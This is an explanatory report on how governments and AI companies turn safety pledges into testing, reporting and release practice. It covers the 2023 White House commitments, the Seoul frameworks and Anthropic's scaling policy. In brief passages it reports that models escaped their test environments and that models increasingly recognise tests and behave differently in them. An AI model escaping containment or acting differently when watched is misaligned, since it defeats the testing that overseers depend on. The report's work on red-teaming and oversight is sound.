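# How governments and AI companies turn safety commitments into testing and release practice

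## What it takes to turn a safety promise into routine practice

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made public promises about safety, often at a government's request. Most are voluntary commitments, which no law requires the company to keep. They cover work that recurs with every new model: testing it for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft and misuse, deciding whether to release it, and telling others when something goes wrong. Governments and companies have set up ongoing arrangements for this work, including written safety policies, agreements for government testing, bodies that pass on warnings and, in a few places, laws.

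A safety promise can start out in general terms, as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on companies' models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

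### The models, the harms and the organisations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, writing software or operating a computer. Developers train frontier models on very large amounts of data. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Because the frontier moves as models improve, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Its definition also includes agents, which are systems built on these models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

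Most of the promises concern a short list of severe harms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on each in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. In cybersecurity, criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Another harm is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. By late September Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases of models getting out of their test environments.

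Developers do most of the safety work themselves, since they have the models and the staff. In the United States, their main government contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests models. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading developers founded in 2023 to write shared practices and exchange information. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for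 general-purpose models.

### One promise, worked through

Two companies can both keep the promise "we will red-team models before release" by running tests that have almost nothing in common. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. One company might give forty contractors an afternoon to get something offensive out of its finished chatbot. Another might give six virologists and security researchers two months with a version that has no safeguards.

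Real red-teaming exercises have varied widely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six of them, on models including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and surveyed the research literature. They found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success, and listed questions that any exercise should answer. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field still had no consensus a year and a half later.

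It matters which version of a model is tested, because developers keep changing it before and after release through further training and added filters. A red team that attacks an early version is testing something the public will never use. But testing only the finished product reveals little about what a thief could do with the weights. It can also be unclear what counts as "release", because companies often open a model to a small group of users first.

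The company then has to choose which risks to test. Testers left to choose for themselves drift towards whatever is easy. Feffer and colleagues describe evaluators with limited time who kept probing one area because it readily produced harmful outputs. Covering every risk seems to be hard even when companies have a list. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence of red-teaming on every risk named in the 2023 White House pledges, and found it at only two of 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

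The choice of tests and the amount of effort can change the result as much as the model does. Bengio and colleagues list factors such as the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. Companies often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that "AI red teaming" now covers so many practices that rates from different exercises are hard to compare. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports also rarely measure what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. Without that baseline, a worrying answer from a model may show only that the information was easy to find.

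Someone then has to act on the findings. Many companies now publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio et al., 2025) says that in many cases these frameworks do not explicitly connect a capability to its possible effect in the world. It adds that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable. If nobody has decided beforehand which findings would stop a release, the people who want to ship the model will be arguing about it in the week it is due to ship.

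Without records, nobody can later tell which of the two exercises took place. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, and in one of those they released the full set of 38,961 attacks. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a successful attack on a biology safeguard is dangerous, but a company can keep a full record without publishing all of it.

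The table completes the promise in one possible way. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Point to settle | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Model | We test the version meant for release, with and without its safeguards, before anyone outside the company can use it. |
| Risks | We cover help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and attempts by the model to leave its test environment. |
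| Tests | People with the model and similar people with only a web search try the same set of tasks. A separate team attacks the safeguards and the test environment. |
| Effort | Specialists spend 400 hours on each risk, and half of them come from outside the company. |
| Trigger | We delay release if the group using the safeguarded model completes a fifth more tasks than the other group, or if the model gets out of its test environment. |
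| Decision | The head of safety decides. The chief executive can overrule only in writing, to the board. |
| Record | We keep a log of every attempt for five years and publish a summary. |

Two teams with this text would do much the same work, but they might still miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. A procedure exact enough to repeat can also become outdated when the next model arrives, so someone needs to be responsible for revising it.

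### Four questions for comparing arrangements

Pledges, frameworks, testing agreements and laws can all leave the same gaps as the red-teaming promise. Four questions help to find them.

To become routine practice, a safety promise has to make clear what a company must do and by when. Wang and colleagues found that the wording of the 2023 pledges was often unclear when they scored companies against them. They broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two of them independently scored all 16 companies. The two scorers agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. The team calls this substantial agreement, though two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. It names ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. If two careful readers of the same documents disagree on about a quarter of the scores, a company's lawyers and a regulator will disagree too.

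It also matters whether anyone outside the company checks its work, since a company can publish its own test results without anyone having verified them. The September accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, but how useful that is will depend on what the auditor gets to see. Governments are not yet well equipped to do the checking themselves. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

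A company that fails to meet a safety commitment may face no consequences, bad publicity, a fine or a blocked release. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", so a signatory that skipped the audit would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty under the accord itself.

Finally, a routine practice has to survive a change of government, competitor or model. In the United States, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI was revoked within two years, but the voluntary pledges from the same year, as Wang and colleagues note, were never undone. CAISI also survived the change of administration, with a new name and a new brief. When NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said the parties had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action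 Plan. Competitors can weaken a practice less visibly, because a company that runs a slow test loses time to a rival that releases a similar model without one.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Many arrangements deal with what happens after someone finds a problem. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities in this area that are often called by the same name.

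| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, within a set time | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the harm |
| Basis | Usually voluntary and dependent on trust | Usually a legal duty or an agreement | The company's own plans, with outside help if needed |

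Suppose a developer's staff discover that phrasing requests a certain way gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. If they warn other developers, whose models may have the same weakness, that is information sharing. If a user has already exploited the weakness and the event meets a legal definition, the developer's notice to the authority is an incident report. The response includes closing the user's account, repairing the safeguard and working out what the user learned.

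Confusing the three causes practical problems. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if warning other companies can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. A short deadline can produce unreliable reports if the form is written as though the company already knows the cause. A duty to report also does not provide the staff to act on the reports.

The Forum also wants reportable incidents defined narrowly, with near misses reported voluntarily. It argues that broad definitions make serious cases hard to pick out from trivial ones. That risk is real, but the companies that would have to file the reports are the Forum's own members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which agreed in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. Under their scheme, a regulator would learn of a near miss only if a company chose to report it. Fewer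 than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The arguments over voluntary measures

The simplest argument for voluntary measures is speed. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, and several generations of models can appear in that time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. A pledge lets companies act before that proof exists. Companies can also try different ways of meeting the same aim and, as Wang and colleagues add, follow one approach across countries with different legal systems.

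Voluntary arrangements can also give governments access to expertise they lack. Much of the knowledge about how a frontier model behaves is held by the company that built it. The U.S. Department of Commerce set up CAISI to draw on that knowledge, as industry's main point of contact for testing and joint research. A company's engineers may speak more freely about a problem they only partly understand to a partner than to a body that can fine their employer.

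Wang and colleagues weigh this against the lack of penalties and, often, monitoring. A company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, do part of the work, or do it in a way that nobody can verify. Good intentions are not always enough, because some measures need many firms to act together, and a voluntary request is less likely to reorganise a market or supply chain.

A pledge can also make matters worse by giving the appearance of action. Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming comes close to "security theater" when it is offered as an answer to every worry about a model. Supporters of the September accord have described it quite differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If lawmakers share Sacks's view, the accord may take the place of stronger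 rules, which Amodei's remark leaves room for.

Much of the disagreement is about what companies would have done without a pledge. A firm that already red-teamed its models can sign a pledge to red-team them and have an excellent compliance record without changing anything. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that signatories report, about six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether the pledge changed what they did. In 2025 they found little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better, since most examples of both were very new.

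## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

The pledges that Wang and colleagues scored date from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. These were the first major commitments that leading AI companies had made to a government. The text is about three pages long. By the end of July 2024, nine more companies had signed a version of it.

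### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. For safety, companies promised to have both their own staff and independent experts red-team major new models. They would test whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons or help with cyberattacks, what it might do when connected to tools or physical systems, whether it could copy itself, and whether it would cause societal harms such as discrimination. They also promised to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

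The security commitments cover theft and hidden flaws. Companies agreed to limit access to a model's unreleased weights to staff who needed them, store the weights securely and run a programme to detect insider threats. They also agreed to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, either through new prizes or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty, which pays people who find software flaws.

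The companies' commitments on trust included marking AI-generated audio and images, for example with a watermark, and publishing reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models. The last two commitments were to research societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the commitments are much easier to check than others. An auditor could find out who has access to a model's weights. But in the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally" to things like protecting children and advancing privacy, and nobody could say when a company had done enough on either.

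The White House set no penalties or deadlines and assigned no one to check compliance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments would generally apply only to the next generation of models. The administration presented them as a stopgap, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called them a valuable first step towards binding rules.

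### Three rounds of signing and a change of scope

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the commitments in September 2023. Officials described the pledges as a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was on its way in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

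The July and September signers agreed to slightly different terms. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier, so it left out every model then available. A company with no prospect of building a model more powerful than GPT-4 could have signed the July text and committed to very little testing.

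For the second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to the signing company's own most advanced model, so a firm well behind the frontier would now take on duties with its next improved model. Officials also loosened the text in places. Red-teamers had to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and officials added a sentence recognising that companies with different roles have different responsibilities.

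Neither version is easy to apply. In the July text, "current" could mean July 2023, in which case more models would qualify each year, or the day of each release, in which case only a new industry leader would qualify. The White House also did not explain how to decide whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, but accepted that other models might also be in scope.

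### How promises became scores

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text, with two to seven per commitment. The three for red-teaming are whether a company red-teams with its own staff, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the work covers all the listed risks. Google got the first point for its company-wide red team and the second for work with independent groups. It missed the third because its technical report on the Gemini models did not cover the effects of system interaction and tool use, so it scored 67% for red-teaming.

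A company's overall score is its total points divided by 30. OpenAI earned 25 points (83.3%) and Apple earned four (13.3%). Apple's points were for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, reporting its models' capabilities, publishing safety research and working on privacy, according to the full score sheets from Wang and colleagues.

The team scored companies only on what they had disclosed themselves by 31 December 2024. They read blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score by choosing what to publish. When the two scorers disagreed, the whole team decided the score.

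### The results

The average score was 53.3%, or 256 points out of 480. Abstracts of different versions of the paper give 52%, 53% or 54%, but the published results and the full table of scores both give 53.3%. Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%) came closest to OpenAI, followed by Amazon and Meta at 66.7% each. No other company scored above 53.3%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks |
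|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 0 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 |

Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three each. The 17% average includes a zero for Palantir, but Wang and colleagues give Palantir all three points by default in their full table because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. That raises the average to 22.9% and leaves ten companies with zero.

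Companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average (69.0%) than those that signed in September (44.6%). Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. These two comparisons largely overlap because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signer, Inflection, scored just 36.7%.

The scoring method also explains part of the gap between Forum members and non-members. Membership alone earned a company two of the four information-sharing points, one for sharing with other companies and one for belonging to a body that passes on information about risks. Together those points add 6.7 percentage points to a company's score, which is at most a fifth of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers' ordinary business was closer to the commitments. That seems likely, since most of them were already building the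 largest models and had staff to test them.

### How much the scores prove

A zero means that the team didn't find enough public evidence to give a point. Adobe, for example, said that it red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Adobe therefore got no point for internal red-teaming, though it may have tested for every risk on the list.

Wang and colleagues note that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. The first commitment also includes a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures in the same reports. This makes it harder to excuse a company for not reporting on red-teaming than for not reporting on security, since companies have good reason to keep private how they protect their model weights.

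But companies can disclose something about their security without helping a thief. Anthropic got its point for insider threats because its published safety policy indicated that it had a programme to address them. Other companies could have raised their scores at little risk by publishing a similar sentence, although that would not show whether the programme works.

Scores that credit a company with keeping a commitment can be as doubtful as zeros. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding reports of flaws, citing a 2023 document as evidence that its bug bounty covered problems with its models. But a year after the first signing, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told the news site Transformer that OpenAI's bounty excluded those problems. Transformer also noted in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and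 Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought most companies technically met most commitments, often with weak measures, because the wording was so loose.

The rule against using journalism also excluded evidence of how well companies did the work. Transformer cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. One whistleblower said that staff "planned the launch after-party" before they knew whether the model was safe. Under a yes-or-no indicator, a company would still get a point for testing if its own documents described it.

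The scoring method also affected the results. The fourth commitment lets companies either offer new prizes or include AI in an existing bounty, but Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so Google and Adobe, which took only the second option, scored 50%. If either option had been enough, eight of the 16 companies would have met the commitment in full, and the average would have been 50% instead of 34%.

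Some scores also look inconsistent. Cohere got the point for reporting its model's limitations because it listed the languages the model supports. OpenAI got no point for a document that described several safety challenges, because it was not a comprehensive account of the model's limits. The study published a reason for every score, which is a strength because readers can find cases like these and disagree.

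Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce audio or images, so the commitment to mark such content did not apply to them, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them the full four points. Without those 32 automatic points, the companies' combined score across all commitments is 224 out of 448, or 50%. The other eight companies averaged about 84% on marking content, so the high score for this commitment is not only due to the automatic points. Apple was the only one of these eight to score zero.

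Earlier reporting broadly supports this picture. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signers what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and reporting. Its reporting, too, relied on what companies chose to tell outsiders.

This evidence does not show that the pledge changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues scored each company once, with no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that had not signed. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which any company selling a product would do anyway. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need to score the same practices before and after signing, and compare signers with similar companies that did not sign.

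Some evidence suggests that the pledge led companies to report more. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, published after the 2024 election, cites progress updates from Google and Salesforce. Salesforce said it had improved its red-teaming and reduced toxic output in one feature. Without the pledge, the companies would not have published updates on it, but they might still have done the work described. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that the commitments were broad and not "game-changing".

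### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend that each future commitment have a specific goal and explain what evidence would show that a company has met it. The details could go in an appendix to keep the main text readable for the public.

They also want commitments tailored to each company or to its place in the AI supply chain. For example, a firm that builds products on other companies' models has few model weights of its own to protect. The White House took this approach in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different platforms.

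Their third recommendation is that the public should be able to verify what companies have done, for instance through six-month progress reports. They praise Anthropic for a web page that listed the actions it had taken on each commitment. Other companies' accounts were less convincing. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, and Salesforce counted a bug bounty toward its commitments without specifying that it covered AI systems. A standard form would make such claims easier to compare, but companies would still be describing their own work. For something like the security of model weights, a confidential inspection would probably reveal more than any public report.

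### After the change of administration

After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to the commitments, and few gave a clear answer. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce replied in general terms, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 (IAPP, *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*). The order had built on the pledges, which had no legal force for him to revoke. Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the decision signalled less support for work on privacy, civil rights and safety. Companies could now drop the commitments without displeasing the White House, which had asked for them under Biden.

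By early March 2025 Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its transparency hub. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed the change, but the pledges on image-based sexual abuse remained. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour the commitments. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page matches its practices to other promises, including the G7's code of conduct and the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. In an email published by the Brennan Center (2025), Amazon said it was still investing in safety in line with the voluntary commitments it had made alongside other AI companies.

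It is unclear when the pledges end. The companies agreed to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but the text does not specify whose regulations. A company could argue that the EU's AI Act or an American state law has already replaced them, at least in part.

Later grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, measure general safety practice rather than how far companies kept these commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in July 2026, using public material and a survey of the companies. The industry's weakest category was existential safety, meaning protection against AI disasters that could threaten humanity's survival. Five companies completed the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral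 did not, and none of them is among the 16 known signatories of the White House pledge. Because the grades cover different companies and indicators, they can't show whether the 53.3% average has risen or fallen.

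## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks companies wrote to meet them

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten months after the first White House pledges. Each of the 16 companies that signed agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to check than the White House pledges because it required a document by a set date. The signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Unlike the White House list, this one included companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

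### What the companies promised

The first four paragraphs of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, set out a sequence of commitments. Companies agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced it. They also agree to explain how they will keep each risk below its threshold and what they will do if a model reaches one. They promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

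The other four paragraphs cover investment in better methods, staff and resources, public reporting, and the role of outsiders. The signers also repeated shortened versions of all eight White House commitments.

The White House had asked companies to test their models and report on them. In Seoul, companies also agreed to decide in advance which results would stop a release. But each company chooses these thresholds itself, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and could set one so high that no model would reach it for years. The main protection is that companies must explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, which lets outsiders object.

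Under the commitments, the signers' approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies publish the changes and their reasons. This applies to the approaches detailed in all eight paragraphs, so on a literal reading even the promise not to deploy can change.

### Who met the deadline

The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. In March 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, analysed nine more, several of them published in the week before the summit. The British government had added signers to its list three days before the deadline, bringing the total to 20.

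| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published a first framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Published only a draft by then | xAI (final version in August 2025) |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

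The last two rows follow METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list that still listed the same six companies as having no framework in December 2025. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

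The Midas Project checked the companies' published safety frameworks against each part of the Seoul commitments. Most signers, including Meta and xAI, fell short on at least one part, according to the group's press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

Even so, the evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect is stronger than the evidence for the White House one. Nine companies that had no safety framework wrote one within ten months of the summit, and the rush in the final week suggests that the deadline was part of the reason. Lawmakers then built on these frameworks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

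### One risk, from threshold to publication

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the Seoul steps can work in practice, and where they leave room for judgement. The version that took effect on 8 July sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, to develop a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19.

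Anthropic does not list the tests that would show whether a model has crossed either line. It used to specify some in advance, but stopped in 2024 because fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off alarms too early. It now describes its tests and their results in a Risk Report. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares company thresholds before the 2026 revisions, quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The company kept a list of worrying biological and chemical capabilities but shared it only with a few organisations, such as the Frontier Model Forum, so other outsiders can't tell how close a model is to the line.

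Anthropic made the first real decision in May 2025, when it applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold then in force, but it could not rule this out.

Under the current rules, Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. They send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members. The board and the Trust must both approve going ahead if the case for it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

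For the lower threshold, the safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Trusted users, such as vetted researchers, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards and protects the model's weights from theft. It promises to keep these measures at least as strong as they are now, though it can replace one with another.

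For the higher threshold, Anthropic's plan is weaker than its advice to the industry. It recommends that any developer with such a model have security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which would make stealing the model difficult even for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises only protections that are at least as strong as those for the lower threshold and cover more kinds of use, along with policy recommendations for governments. It says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide advice on its own.

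Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It can remove sensitive passages from the public version but must disclose each cut, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. A report needs outside review only if it covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the cuts would prevent readers from judging the risk. A report on a model that crosses only the weapons thresholds therefore needs no outside review unless the Trust asks for one. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

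### Grading the frameworks

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Each framework gets between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

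The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings for the frameworks part of its index. Its reviewers gave letter grades without fixed weights.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
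| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |

The institute also graded four companies that had no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, partly for having dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The percentages are very low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, as they acknowledge. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. A more useful comparison is with what other AI companies already promise. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions would score 75% and the median is 20%. Governance is also the easiest area to improve, because companies don't need new science to appoint a risk officer or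 hire an auditor.

Risk analysis is harder, and even the best provisions for it add up to only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" that have no measurable meaning. The companies also scored close to zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has thought of yet.

Like the White House scores, these scores measure only what companies wrote down. xAI got 75% for its commitment to publish risk information, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising to share evaluation results. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The team disclosed this and published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

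The two assessments rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. Meta did slightly better in the assessment of the written frameworks because it describes specific attack scenarios, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company, while Google DeepMind more often says that it "may" do something. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who could also draw on a company survey, preferred Google DeepMind but criticised it for not making clear who can halt a release. They noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisers, and that Meta's board has no specified power over deployment.

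### How the promises changed

Anthropic had loosened parts of its framework well before 2026. In October 2024 it admitted several small lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. It extended the limit to six months, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025 it decided that its stronger security standard did not need to protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

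The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic revised its safety framework. According to GovAI, the company had committed since 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The new version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the company that stopped can do less safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

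Anthropic now promises to delay a model capable of largely automating AI research in two situations. One is when Anthropic is clearly ahead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The other is when all its close competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs. If even one close competitor has weak safeguards, neither rule applies, although Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

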